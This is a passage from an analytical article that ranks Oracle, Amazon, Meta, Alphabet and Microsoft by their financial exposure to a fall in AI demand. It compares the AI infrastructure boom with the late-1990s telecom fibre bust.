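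None of these institutions predicts a crash, and the Bank of England found that November's falls had done little damage in other markets. But the hedge view's claim that the core business is protected gets weaker as the spending grows. When Alphabet spent $13 billion a quarter, it could have stopped without much effect on anyone's advertising budget. If all the hyperscalers stopped now, they might help cause a recession that would hurt their core businesses.

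### The five companies by exposure

The table ranks the companies from most to least exposed to a general fall in demand for AI.

| Company | Profit from the core business | Debt and commitments | Dependence on AI labs | Other uses for the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oracle | small beside its commitments | heavy borrowing, very long leases | very high, mostly on OpenAI | few |
| 2. Amazon | large, but mostly from renting out computers | capex well above operating cash flow | substantial, on OpenAI and Anthropic | other cloud customers, its shop |
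| 3. Meta | large, from advertising | may need hundreds of billions from outside | low, since it mostly buys compute | advertising and its apps |
| 4. Alphabet | very large, mostly from advertising | very large commitments and guarantees | probably high, but unpublished | Search, YouTube, cloud customers |
| 5. Microsoft | large, from software and cloud | own cash probably still covers capex | high, on OpenAI | its software, cloud customers |

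Oracle's core business, unlike the others', might not be able to cover the loss. By November 2025 Oracle had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, which come to about $15 billion a year if they last 17 years on average. That is two thirds of its operating cash flow in the previous twelve months, and it excludes the cost of servers. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to find new tenants or renegotiate, with much less money in reserve than Alphabet or Microsoft.

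Amazon ranks above Meta in exposure because a slowdown would directly hit AWS, its main source of profit. Much of AWS's ordinary work, such as storing companies' data, would continue, but Amazon has no separate business as profitable as Meta's advertising. If a recession cut advertising as well, Meta could easily be worse off than Amazon. Meta also has the least experience of renting out spare servers, and only Zuckerberg can decide when it stops spending.

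Microsoft is last because it has built cautiously and because businesses need its software whether or not AI succeeds. Its rank depends more on the type of slowdown than Alphabet's does. If only OpenAI got into trouble, Microsoft would probably move up to second, behind Oracle, because it supplies and partly owns OpenAI.

### What happened to the telecoms builders

The ECB has compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble and warned that a wave of large share offerings could signal late-stage exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The hyperscalers are more like the companies that built the internet's networks than the websites of that era, because they also spend their money on physical equipment.

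In the late 1990s, companies such as Global Crossing, Level 3 and Williams laid fibre-optic cable between the same big cities and under the same oceans, each expecting to win a large share of the traffic. New equipment then let each strand of fibre carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the builders had planned, and prices collapsed.

The builders paid for the work mostly with bonds and new shares, and some borrowed from their suppliers. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000. One of those customers was Winstar, which linked office buildings by radio. When Lucent refused to lend it more in April 2001, Winstar went bankrupt, and another telephone company, IDT, bought most of its business for about $42 million.

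Global Crossing failed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, later took control of it for $250 million. WorldCom, which owed about $41 billion, went bankrupt that July. It had a large core business in long-distance calls, but their price was falling along with the price of internet capacity. WorldCom hid the damage by recording billions of dollars of running costs as capital expenditure. It came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon, whose local telephone networks had remained profitable, bought it in 2006.

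The comparison with the telecom bust best fits the weaker parts of the AI boom. Oracle and the specialist AI clouds have borrowed heavily to build for a few customers, and suppliers are again investing in the companies that buy from them. WorldCom's failure is also a warning to Amazon, because an established business offers little protection if prices fall there as well as in the new business.

The comparison with the telecoms crash fits Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta much less well. They have paid for most of their data centres out of profit, and customers are using nearly all existing AI capacity, whereas most of the telecoms companies' fibre lay unused. The telecoms case also doesn't show that a technology boom has to end badly for investors. Wang and Chen cite research which found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average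 returns.

Investing in AI is riskier than investing in fibre because servers have shorter useful lives. Fibre can last for decades, so the buyers of Global Crossing's cables, who paid a fraction of what they cost to build, could wait for demand to catch up. Servers bought cheaply in 2029 might be worth running for only a few more years, and most of the lasting value would be in the buildings and their grid connections. Alphabet and Microsoft would be natural buyers, as Verizon was for MCI, provided they hadn't already built more than they needed.
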